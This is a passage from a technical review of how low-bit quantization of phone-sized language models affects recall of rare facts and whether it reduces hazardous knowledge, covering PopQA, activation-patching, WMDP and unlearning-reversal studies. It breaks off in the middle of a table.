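The overall score is the average of the seven tiers, which is 47% for Qwen3.6 27B. If the model got every question in tiers 5 to 7 wrong, its overall score would fall by 2.4 points. Migdał's chart of overall scores runs from 50% down to 35%, which suggests that the worst 2-bit versions lost much more than that. If so, most of the lost correct answers came from the easier tiers, even if the hardest tiers lost a larger share of their correct answers.

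The hardest tiers are also noisy. With 200 questions per tier, 3% and 4% are about six and eight correct answers, and some of those are probably guesses. SmolLM2-360M, which has 362 million parameters, scored 18% on tier 7, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 20%, although on tier 3 it scored 13% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, mainly hard ones, as ambiguous or having wrong answers. Bojie Li replied that AI agents had generated the benchmark in about four days, and later removed 89 questions. Migdał describes a benchmark of 1,400 questions, so the test probably included the faulty ones. The faulty questions matter less here than in the benchmark's original use, estimating undisclosed model sizes, because Migdał compares a model with copies of itself. But they leave fewer usable questions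 in the tiers where the model already knows little.

Phone-sized models recall so few facts above tier 3 that quantization can remove almost nothing there. Their scores from tier 4 up are below 10%, apart from Gemma 3 4B's 13% on tier 7, which looks like guessing because the model scored only 3% on tier 6. Some of these models may already have been running at reduced precision, since Bojie Li lists quantization by hosting companies as a source of noise. The facts they could lose to quantization are mostly in tiers 2 and 3, such as the name of Saturn's second-largest moon or the composer of the opera *Prince Igor*. If hazardous details are as obscure as tier 5 facts, a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters lacks most of them at any precision.

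### Popular and obscure subjects at 3 bits

Chang and colleagues quantized Mistral-12B to 3 bits with two post-training methods and compared its PopQA scores before and after. They divided the questions into eight groups by the popularity of their subjects. Accuracy fell most, by more than 10 percentage points, for subjects with roughly 600 to 63,000 page views a month. It fell least for the most and least popular subjects. In the other models they tested, accuracy also usually fell less on questions about unpopular subjects.

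This pattern is more reliable for the groups in the middle of the popularity range than for those at either end. The groups with the largest losses contain about 7,200 questions, half of the dataset. The least popular group has only 112 questions and the most popular has 133, so a single answer changes either group's score by nearly a percentage point.

They found a similar pattern in 10,000 passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Here they defined long-tail text as passages on which the full-precision Llama3-70B had a loss of at least 4. Quantizing that model to 3 bits with AWQ raised its loss on those passages by an average of 0.14, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by about 13%. On passages with a loss of 1 or less, the average rise was 0.67, which roughly halves that probability. With GPTQ, the average rises were 0.30 on the long-tail passages and 1.00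 on the low-loss ones.

This is weaker evidence about rare facts than the PopQA result. A loss of 4 means the model already gave the correct token a probability of only about 2%, so it may have had little relevant knowledge for rounding to disturb. Some of the passages with very low loss may be text the model had memorized, in which case a large error there would be a sign of lost memory. The measurement is also biased toward this pattern, because the same starting loss is used to define rarity and subtracted to calculate the damage.

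Chang and colleagues contrast these results with three earlier studies. Ahia and colleagues (2021) removed weights from translation models for languages with little training data, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) compressed multilingual models, and Marchisio and colleagues (2024) quantized multilingual language models. The long tail in those studies consisted largely of little-used languages, and a model's command of such a language might deteriorate for different reasons than its recall of a single fact, such as a person's birthplace.

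### The floor effect

A score that starts low can fall by only a few points even if the model loses most of the facts it could recall. Suppose quantization lowers a model's score from 5% to 2% on rare facts and from 60% to 48% on common ones. The score falls by only 3 points on rare facts and by 12 on common ones, but the model has lost 60% of the rare facts it could recall and 20% of the common ones.

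Rounding could produce both patterns without singling out rare facts. Suppose that each fact has a strength, *x*, that determines the chance *p* of recalling it, and that rounding lowers every strength by the same small amount, δ:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \text{points lost} \approx \delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{share lost} \approx \delta\,(1-p)$$

The loss in percentage points is greatest when *p* is 50%, because the curve is steepest there. The loss as a share of *p* keeps growing as *p* falls. The exact results for a δ of 0.5, which is also invented, are as follows.

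| Recall at full precision | Recall after rounding | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 38% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 34% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 | 6% |

The column of points lost peaks in the middle, as Mistral-12B's PopQA results do, and the column of shares fits Migdał's conclusion, so both studies can be right.

Whether the floor effect fully reconciles them depends on how well Mistral-12B did on the rarest subjects before quantization. A 2-point loss would be two fifths of its correct answers if it had started at 5%, but only a tenth if it had started at 20%, in which case rare facts really were more robust. Lucky guesses also complicate the comparison. If a model can often guess a person's country from their name, rounding may leave that answer intact even though the model never knew the fact.

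The share lost is the better measure for the safety argument, which is about how much of the full-precision model's hazardous knowledge remains in the model on the phone. The share matters even more when someone needs several details at once. If a model has an 80% chance of keeping each of five details, independently of the others, it has about a 33% chance of keeping all five. At 40% per detail, that chance falls to about 1%. Real details aren't independent, though, and a person may find a missing one elsewhere.

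Losing a large share of rare facts can also mean losing little knowledge, if the model knew few of them to begin with. In the first example, the full-precision model knew only 5% of the rare facts, so it was a poor source of them even before quantization. A developer should therefore report how much knowledge remains as well as the share that quantization removed.

### Following the answers a model used to get right

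A change in accuracy is a net figure, so it can hide much larger losses. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly, then loses a share ℓ of those answers and gains a share *g* of the ones it had wrong, its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-\ell) + (1-a)\,g$$

Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 66 of those 300 wrong (22%) but gets 35 of the other 700 right (5%). Its score falls to 269, a net loss of only 10%. Such gains offset losses most for rare facts, because the model starts with many more wrong answers than right ones.

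*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) counts only answers that were right before compression. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.3% of its correct answers on PopQA and 26.3% on Head-to-Tail, another test that covers both popular and obscure subjects. These losses are much larger than the 3 to 8% net falls that Wang and colleagues usually found at 4 bits, although the tests differ. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. Such guesses inflate the losses most for rare facts, because they make up a larger share of the model's few correct answers there.

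*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) deals with this problem by taking the model's confidence into account. The researchers gave four models the same 2,000 trivia questions and estimated how common each fact was by counting how many of the other models knew the answer. They then rounded each model's activations, the signals passing between its layers, to 4 bits. Among answers originally given with similar confidence, the models lost 38 to 56% of those no other model knew, but only 9 to 12% of those all three others knew.

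Random noise did nearly the same damage as the rounding error. This fits the idea that any disturbance removes weakly stored facts first. But the experiment rounded activations, and rounding weights may have a different effect.

Two studies of lookup tables also suggest that rare facts are lost first. Some recent models store values for short sequences of words in large tables, separate from the main network. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reduced these tables to 2 bits in a Qwen model. Among the PopQA questions the model had previously answered correctly, new errors were less common for more popular subjects, and the interval around this estimate excluded zero. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) read the tables of a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model at 1 bit, and in both, accuracy fell least for the most popular quarter of PopQA subjects. Neither study changed the rest of the network, so the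 results may not carry over to a phone model with 2-bit weights throughout.

In *ACE-Compression* (2026), compressed models usually kept more of their score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, than on RoleEval, which tests knowledge of particular people and characters. The gap was modest with quantization and wider when compression removed weights. The two tests differ in more than rarity, so this result only mildly supports the idea that rare facts are lost first.

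Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) measured rarity by how often a word is used and found that small, heavily quantized models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were more robust. The same paper describes a study of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, apparently *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, that found the opposite for facts. Under eleven compression methods, the models lost more of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones. If "more" means a larger share, the floor effect can't explain the result, and the study is the strongest evidence against the premise that rare facts are lost first.

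A model probably loses a larger share of its rare facts than of its common ones when PTQ reduces its weights to 3 bits or fewer. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because several rounded something other than the main weights. Chang and colleagues tested nothing below 3 bits, where their methods left the models unusable.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tested a model's recall of the same facts, graded by training frequency, before and after the kind of quantization that phones use. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) comes close. It reports that models trained in 4-bit formats learn rare facts more slowly. On a scale where 1 means no slowdown, the slowdown after the same amount of training text was 1.26 to 1.38 for the NVFP4 format and 1.46 to 1.70 for MXFP4. Between models with the same loss, it was still 1.17 to 1.32 for NVFP4 and 1.25 to 1.53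 for MXFP4, so matching the loss would still leave a 4-bit model behind on rare facts. But these models were trained at low precision from the start, whereas phone makers usually compress a model that has already learned the facts.

A direct test would need an open model such as OLMo, whose training text researchers can search. They could count how often each of several thousand facts appears in that text, ask the full-precision model about each fact in several wordings, and keep only the facts it reliably gets right, which would remove most lucky guesses. They would then compress the model to about 2 bits with QAT, add recovery adapters, and ask the same questions again.

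The rarest group of facts would need many questions. If the model knows 5% of the answers, 2,000 questions yield only 100 known facts, and a measured loss of 40% of those facts would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The researchers would also have to train a full-precision copy on the same text for as long as the quantization-aware training lasted. Otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of rounding from ordinary forgetting during further training.

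Facts should be counted separately in the text used for quantization-aware training (QAT), because Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that a model converted to ternary weights lost most of its knowledge and then relearned part of it. Suppose QAT uses a random 1% of the original training text. A fact that appeared 10,000 times in the original would appear about 100 times in the sample, while one that appeared 50 times would have only about a 40% chance of appearing at all. QAT could therefore favour common facts even if rounding did not. If the developer instead chose text that repeated a rare fact and omitted a more common one, the rare fact could survive while the common one was lost.

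## How rounding errors disturb recall inside the model

If a quantized model no longer outputs Florence as Dante's birthplace, the fact may have been erased from its weights. It may instead be masked, meaning the weights still encode it but rounding errors overwhelm it before it reaches the output.

Someone can recover a masked fact without already having it, by reducing the error in the right part of the model or rephrasing the question, but an erased fact has to come from outside, through new training data or a document. Someone trying to get hazardous details out of a phone model could therefore benefit from unmasking facts, but would have to find the erased ones elsewhere.

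Many facts probably fall in between. Rounded weights might still favour Florence over most cities, but no longer over Rome.

### Telling masked facts from erased ones

In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to distinguish knowledge that a compressed model still holds but fails to recall ("displaced") from knowledge it has lost ("forgotten"). They quantized Llama-7B to 3 bits with GPTQ, then compared how well two repairs worked when trained on the same amount of text. One added small matrices of new weights, which could hold relearned facts. The other left the weights unchanged and trained a short string of artificial tokens to place before each question. These tokens could only redirect what the model already held.

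The model's score on TriviaQA rose from 33.0% to 34.9% with the largest set of added weights and to 36.4% with the best trained prompts. Hoang and colleagues concluded that quantization mostly displaces knowledge, but their results show only that it displaces some. The average gain over nine tasks was only about one point even with the prompts, and a trained prompt can raise a score by teaching the model what kind of answer to give.

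In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test that needs only a model's answers. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a fact, and ask it to finish the sentence or answer a question about that fact. If more than half of the gradable answers are right, the fact counts as encoded. It counts as known only if the model also passes four questions without the passage. Two of these give the answer and ask for the subject.

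The strongest models tested encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly. This is compatible with the earlier point that longer reasoning can't add facts, because the recovered facts were already in the weights.

Smaller models generally encoded fewer of the facts, so a phone-sized model probably lacks many obscure facts even before quantization. Calderon and colleagues did not test quantized models, so the evidence on how rounding affects factual recall comes mostly from examining models' internals.

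### Signal and noise

In their 2026 retention study, Zhou and colleagues also measured how far rounding disturbs a model's activations. They run the same text through the full-precision and quantized models. The full-precision activation *h* is the signal, and the quantized model's departure from it is the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares their energies, meaning their squares added up over the text:

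$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum h^2}{\sum (\hat{h} - h)^2}$$

Decibels measure the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. At 0 decibels the two are equal, at 10 the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and at 20 it has a hundred times.

For the error that rounding introduces in a single set of weights, the ratio splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = M + S - N$$

$$M = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert \delta\rVert^2}, \quad S = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{E}[(w\cdot x)^2]}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}, \quad N = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{E}[(\delta\cdot x)^2]}{\lVert \delta\rVert^2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

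Here *w* is the list of original weights, δ is the list of rounding errors in them, *x* is the incoming activations, and E is an average over the text. *M* is the size of the weights relative to their errors. *S* measures how strongly the input excites the weights, and *N* measures how strongly it excites the errors.

Take the four weights from the earlier rounding example, −0.27, −0.04, 0.08 and 0.21, which became −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.125 and the squares of the changes to 0.013, so *M* is 9.8 decibels whatever the input. The other two terms depend on what arrives:

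| Input | Exact output | Output after rounding | *M* | *S* | *N* | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 9.8 | −0.4 | −2.6 | 12.0 |
| (0, −1, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 9.8 | −6.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

With the same rounded weights, the signal has 16 times the energy of the noise on the first input but less than three times on the second. The second input produces only a weak signal and is almost aligned with the rounding errors. Rounding can therefore damage the recall of one fact while preserving another.

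Zhou and colleagues found that removing bits lowers the ratio almost entirely by changing *M*. The quantization method also affects *N*. At 3 bits, SpQR did best because its errors were both small and poorly aligned with the activations, while round-to-nearest did badly on both measures. AWQ's errors were fairly small but more closely aligned with the activations.

The text matters only through *S* and *N*. The researchers compared Wikipedia articles, everyday situations and school mathematics problems. The mathematics problems had the lowest ratio, mainly because their activations lined up with the errors. The model read the other two kinds of text without having to recall anything. A rare fact might also have a low ratio if it excites the weights only weakly, but the researchers did not measure this.

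The ratio is a good guide to overall damage. When two versions of a model differed only in bit-width, the one with the higher ratio kept more of its benchmark score in 98% of comparisons. When they differed only in method, this held in 87 to 89%. For models of different sizes, the result depended on how the researchers averaged the ratio. The ratio in a typical channel (one position in the list of activations) identified the better model 88 to 89% of the time, but a single ratio for the whole model did no better than chance.

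### How errors grow from layer to layer

Each layer receives the errors of all the layers before it and adds its own. Zhou and colleagues describe this with the inverse ratio, noise divided by signal, written *R*:

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

*Q* is the new error from layer *l*, and *G* is the gain, which is above 1 when the layer amplifies the error it receives and below 1 when the layer damps it.

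Small differences in gain compound across layers. If each of 30 layers adds an error of 0.01 and the gain is 1, the noise ends at 0.30 of the signal's energy. A gain of 1.05 raises that to 0.66, and a gain of 0.95 lowers it to 0.16. These figures are invented, but the formula tracked the measured errors closely in Qwen3 models at 3 bits.

In those models, most of the error at any depth came from earlier layers. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, amplified this inherited error through much of their middle layers. Models with 4 billion or more multiplied it by a factor closer to 1 and generally introduced less new error. This helps explain why small models lose more at 3 bits. It also means that the models usually run on phones are near the size at which errors begin to compound.

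### Clean activations at 3 bits

If accumulated error causes most of the performance loss, removing it partway through the model should restore performance even when the weights stay rounded. Chang and colleagues tested this with activation patching on the tenth of their 10,000 web passages on which quantization hurt performance most. They ran each passage through the full-precision model, saved its activations, and inserted some of them into the 3-bit model as it processed the same passage.

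In each layer, attention moves information between words, and the feed-forward block then processes each word's position separately. The researchers patched one or the other throughout the upper half of the model. The table gives perplexity after AWQ.

| Model | Full precision | 3-bit | 3-bit, clean feed-forward outputs | 3-bit, clean attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 | 12.26 | 9.73 | 11.12 |
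| Llama3-8B | 5.62 | 10.68 | 5.95 | 9.27 |
| Mistral-12B | 5.60 | 8.67 | 6.05 | 7.61 |
| Llama3-70B | 2.66 | 5.25 | 2.73 | 4.73 |

Clean feed-forward outputs closed 85 to 97% of the gap. Clean attention outputs closed 20 to 40%.

Restoring weights helped much less. Chang and colleagues returned the last seven layers of Mistral-12B, 18% of the total, to 16 bits. Perplexity fell only from 8.67 to 8.05, which reversed about a fifth of the increase caused by quantization. Precise weights in the late layers help little when the activations reaching them are already wrong.

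Each feed-forward block has a gate, which controls how much of each signal passes through. In a 3-bit Llama3-8B made with another method, the rounded gates still worked when they received clean inputs. The model's perplexity was 11.02. Restoring every gate's weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45, while leaving those weights at 3 bits and giving the gates clean inputs lowered it to 6.53.

The researchers also found why quantization harms the model more on some passages than on others. Layers add their outputs to a running total, and a normalization step rescales that total before each feed-forward block. In most passages a few very large values dominate the total, and normalization shrinks them. Passages with fewer such values have a smaller total before normalization but larger activations after it, and these multiply the errors in the rounded weights. The size of the total in the final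 layer of the full-precision model had a correlation of −0.58 to −0.83 with the damage at 3 bits.

For the average word in a badly degraded passage, accumulated error explains most of the loss. The patching results don't show that any particular fact survived, partly because perplexity is a weak check on rare facts. More importantly, the clean activations come from the full-precision model, which still has the facts. When that model reads "Dante was born in", its feed-forward outputs may already carry "Florence", so inserting them into the quantized model could supply the answer even if rounding had erased the fact.

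The same ambiguity affects Wang and colleagues' work on individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward blocks. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the right answer, for four types of fact that quantization had damaged, such as who a person's mother is. After quantization to 4 or 8 bits, fewer neurons reached the full-precision cutoff for the top 300, and the number fell most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons' contributions fell most in the final two layers, while in Llama-3-8B they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose at the end.

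Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization degrades information stored in the late layers. But a late neuron can also contribute less because it receives a distorted input, so its lower score could mean that the information is masked rather than erased. Chang and colleagues' weight restoration makes this explanation plausible. Neither result overturns the other, because Chang and colleagues restored weights in 3-bit models, while Wang and colleagues studied 4-bit and 8-bit ones.

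### Weak signals at 4 bits

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on factual recall. They tested prompts such as "The capital of … is" on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, quantized with GPTQ. They focused mainly on facts that the full-precision model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong.

The right answer usually remained among the 4-bit model's leading candidates, often in the top five. To find where the answer weakened, the researchers decoded the activations after each layer as if that layer were the last. The answer still appeared in the middle and late layers, but less strongly than at full precision, and another word ended up ranked above it. The feed-forward outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the full-precision model, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical.

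They then tried to recover the lost answers without any training. First, they kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral, this meant storing the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Second, they found the layer with the most confident prediction and gave that prediction more influence on the output.

| Model | Right answers lost at 4 bits | Recovered by protecting weights | Recovered by both steps |
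|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,116 of 7,777 (27%) | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 507 of 4,294 (12%) | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 497 of 4,055 (12%) | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 774 of 6,375 (12%) | 33.9% | 64.1% |

Amplifying a prediction is better evidence of masking than protecting weights is. Protection draws on the full-precision model, so it may restore information that rounding had removed, whereas amplification only strengthens what the protected model already computed. In Qwen3-8B, adding amplification doubled the share of recovered answers, so the protected model still encoded the additional facts but had failed to give them. The table reports amplification only in combination with protection, though, so some of those facts may have depended on the protected weights.

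The recovery rates probably overstate how well the repair works. The 4-bit model scored zero on these facts because the researchers chose only facts it had failed to recall, and many of those failures were narrow misses that almost any change to the model might have reversed. The strength of the amplification also differed from model to model, and the table doesn't count correct answers that the repair may have turned into wrong ones.

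### Collapse at 2 bits

With GPTQ at 2 bits, the same models failed in a different way. The right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the models produced common words such as "the" instead. Decoding each layer showed no trace of the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced this to components that no longer worked properly. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, over 30% of the gate's inputs changed sign, which switched off neurons that should have been active and activated others that should have been off. The overlap between the most active neurons before and after quantization was about 0.1, so fewer than one in five of the original neurons remained in the most active group. Attention also spread across the text instead of concentrating on the relevant words.

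At 4 bits, patching clean activations into an early layer at the last word of the subject restored much of the right answer's probability, because the later layers could still use them. At 2 bits, the same patching had almost no effect.

None of the training-free repairs the researchers tried worked at 2 bits. The methods that had succeeded at 4 bits failed, and so did EoRA, which calculates a small correction matrix for each layer. The researchers conclude that a collapsed model needs reconstruction, for example by fine-tuning.

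One of their own experiments suggests that a model can collapse this way while its weights still encode the facts. They rounded only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits and left the other 30 at full precision. On facts the model still recalled after 4-bit quantization, accuracy fell from 100% to 42%. With the first six layers rounded, it fell to 2.5%. The untouched layers still held whatever they had held before, but the model could no longer retrieve it. A failed recall test therefore doesn't reveal whether a collapsed model's weights still encode the fact.

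Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that 2-bit storage does not always cause collapse. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested 2-bit models made with AQLM, which stores each group of weights as pointers to entries in learned tables. The models judged whether simple statements were true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. Llama-3-70B scored 98.1% at full precision and 96.3% at 2 bits.

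The smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.2% to 85.1% in one 2-bit version, and to 68.5% in another with a different arrangement of tables. On negated statements ("The city of … is not in …"), the first version scored 92.0% and the second 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Fu and colleagues took both versions ready-made from a public collection. Both have 2-bit weights and were tuned with the same method, so neither the bit width nor the tuning method explains the difference. The test measures recognition of mostly well-known facts, so it provides little evidence about how well a model produces obscure ones. But the results show that 2 bits per weight need not destroy a model's ability to process facts.

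### Which description fits which precision

At 4 bits, most losses from PTQ are better described as masking. The right answer stays near the top of the model's ranking, the layers function much as they did before quantization, and training-free repairs recover many answers. A developer therefore can't conclude that a fact has been removed because a 4-bit model fails to give it once.

At 3 bits, masking probably still accounts for much of the loss, but the evidence is less direct. Chang and colleagues showed that accumulated error dominates, but they measured perplexity rather than factual recall. Hoang and colleagues got only small gains from trained prompts, which suggests that either much of the lost knowledge was erased or their prompts were poor at retrieving it.

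At 2 bits with GPTQ, neither term fits well. The model can't carry out the computation that recall requires, so its answers don't show what remains in the weights. Some information must be missing, since a 2-bit file can hold less, but these experiments can't show which facts were lost.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns PTQ, and Zhou and colleagues warn against applying their figures to QAT. There is some evidence that the findings extend to QAT at 3 bits. Chang and colleagues tested EfficientQAT, a light form of QAT, and on Llama3-70B it damaged largely the same passages as PTQ, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues needed about 10 billion tokens of QAT to bring 3-bit models near full-precision accuracy, and the weights mostly stayed close to their original values. Error that masks facts after PTQ could therefore persist, in a weaker form, after QAT.

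The 2-bit models on phones are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues found that 2-bit training took about 30 billion tokens to level off and changed the weights much more. A model changed that much may represent the same fact differently. Its activations would then look noisy compared with the original's even where its answers were right, and clean activations from the original might not fit its later layers. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's tiny models, QAT kept some facts at precisions where they could measure none after PTQ, so the collapse that follows GPTQ is a poor guide to what happens in the models on phones.

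Calderon and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it doesn't compare activations. If a 2-bit phone model can complete a fact in its original passage but can't answer a direct question about it, the fact is masked. If the model fails at both while its full-precision version succeeds, the fact has more likely been erased, though a prompt nobody tried might still retrieve it.

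## What quantization does to hazardous knowledge in shipped weights

Most recall experiments used harmless facts such as capitals, birthplaces and trivia. Only some hazardous knowledge behaves like the rarest of these facts, but the safety argument relies on the assumption that all of it does.

### Background, details and know-how

Textbook background, such as how infections spread or how computers exchange messages, makes up a large part of the scientific and technical text on the web. It appears thousands of times in a model's training data, in different words, so quantization is unlikely to remove it without also breaking the model.

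The argument applies better to specific technical details. A particular value or condition may appear in only a handful of specialist papers, and a model quantized to 3 bits or fewer probably loses a larger share of such facts than of common ones.

Practitioners seldom write down practical know-how, such as the early signs that a procedure is going wrong, so a language model lacks most of it at any precision.

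Text about hazardous subjects isn't especially rare. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats, then searched a 500-billion-token web dataset for documents that used several of them. About 8% matched. Many of these were harmless biology. In a smaller dataset, a more careful filter cleared roughly half of the documents the list had flagged. Even so, the subject as a whole is not in the long tail. Only individual details within it can be.

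It is uncertain how much those details limit misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict what happens in a laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan, in which multiple-choice tests are preliminary and a more ambitious test has people do safe laboratory work with and without a model's help.

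If hands-on skill is the main obstacle to misuse in biology and chemistry, a model's loss of some details makes misuse only a little harder. The loss would matter more to a skilled person who lacks just those details. Cyberattacks depend less on hands-on skill, and an attacker can often test an attempt immediately and correct it, so quantization's damage to reasoning may matter more there than missing facts.

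### How small losses compound

A task that needs many details magnifies small losses. If a model recalls each of *n* facts with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that it recalls all of them is

$$P = r^n$$

If a task needs ten facts and a model recalls each independently with 90% probability, it has a 35% chance of recalling all ten. If quantization lowered recall to 80%, that chance would fall to 11%. A one-ninth drop in recall would therefore cut the chance of recalling all ten by more than two thirds.

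The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these invented cases show.

| Assumption | Chance of having all ten at 90% recall | At 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent facts | 35% | 11% |
| Two groups of five, each recalled or lost as a whole | 81% | 64% |
| Ten independent facts, and the user finds half of the missing ones elsewhere | 60% | 35% |
| Ten independent facts, and the user finds nine in ten of the missing ones elsewhere | 90% | 82% |

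Facts about one subject are unlikely to be lost independently, because they tend to appear in the same documents and an error in one layer of the model can disturb many of them together. The surviving background knowledge may also help a person work out a missing detail or find a substitute for it.

A user can also look up missing facts and give them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with a language model's help and used them to test models whose training data they had filtered to remove such material. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A low-bit model that still understands what it reads could presumably do the same.

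But the researchers also point out that anyone who can look up a fact can use it without the model. A model that loses an easily found fact is therefore only slightly safer. The compounding argument matters mainly for details that are hard to find elsewhere.

It also assumes that the model knew nearly all the details before quantization. At 50% recall, the chance of getting all ten right is about 0.1% even without quantization, and phone-sized models recall far fewer than half of the obscure facts in trivia tests. For most of these models, small size reduces that chance more than low precision does.

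### Wrong details

A model that loses a fact often gives a different answer instead of "I don't know". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared written answers from a model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit version scored within 1% of the original on MMLU, but its written answers had more mistakes, rambled more and often didn't follow instructions. The comparison of written answers was based on reading samples and didn't measure how confident the wrong ones sounded.

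A confidently stated error can hinder someone who intends harm, and looking things up helps less when the user doesn't know which details to check. The error can also endanger the user and people nearby. People with good intentions are at risk too, since someone who asks how to store a toxic product safely may depend on an equally rare detail.

### Hazard tests at lower precision

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts chose questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model knows the surrounding field.

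Few studies have run it on the same unmodified model at several precisions. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurements, using AWQ and GPTQ on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the paper's averages for the biology and cybersecurity questions alongside MMLU. Retention is again corrected for guessing, with negative values set to zero.

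| Weights | WMDP score | WMDP retention | MMLU score | MMLU retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 58% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 57% | 97% | 60% | 95% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 56% | 94% | 60% | 95% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 52% | 82% | 53% | 76% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 45% | 61% | 46% | 57% |
| 2-bit, AWQ | 24% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| 2-bit, GPTQ | 25% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

At 4 bits, the model kept nearly all of its measured hazardous knowledge. At 3 bits it lost a substantial part, but it lost at least as much general knowledge. At 2 bits it scored no better than chance on WMDP, but its perplexity rose from 5.5 to more than 3,000, so it no longer worked as a language model. None of these settings removed hazardous knowledge while preserving general knowledge. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed weights instead of rounding them, scores for hazardous and general knowledge again fell at almost the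 same rate.

These results don't apply directly to phones, because the tested model has 8 billion parameters and wasn't trained after rounding. Apple's 2-bit on-device model improved slightly on MMLU after QAT and recovery adapters. If WMDP scores follow MMLU scores in Apple's model too, that model probably kept most of the hazardous knowledge that multiple-choice questions can detect.

Like MMLU, WMDP tests recognition rather than recall, and guessing strategies can raise scores on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so 25% is too low a baseline for a model that has learned such tricks. They made two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, which is closer to a test of recall. There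 appear to be no published results for either version across bit-widths.

Small models have less hazardous knowledge to lose. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, which would fit easily on a phone, scores 51% in biology, 37% in chemistry and 34% in cybersecurity. The biology score is only 5 points above the longest-answer rule, which is too close to guessing for reliable retention figures. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) also found this problem with small models.

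Measuring the effect of quantization requires testing one model at each precision in the same study, because a model's score can vary between studies. Qwen3-8B scored 74% on the biology questions in *KUDA* (2026) and 80% in *Forgetting That Sticks*, by Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026). This difference is larger than any change in score that 4-bit rounding caused in Llama-3-8B.

### How rounding can bring knowledge back

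Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model by unlearning, which is further training that makes the model worse on chosen material. Quantization can reverse this. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

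The targeted knowledge came from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, not from hazardous material. The table shows how closely the models' answers to questions about the news matched the correct ones, and higher scores mean more knowledge. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the right answer less likely. Negative preference optimization trains the model to treat the targeted text as a bad answer. In all three unlearned models, the researchers combined the unlearning method with a safeguard for other knowledge.

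| Model | Targeted articles, full precision | Targeted, 8-bit | Targeted, 4-bit | Other articles, full precision | Other, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
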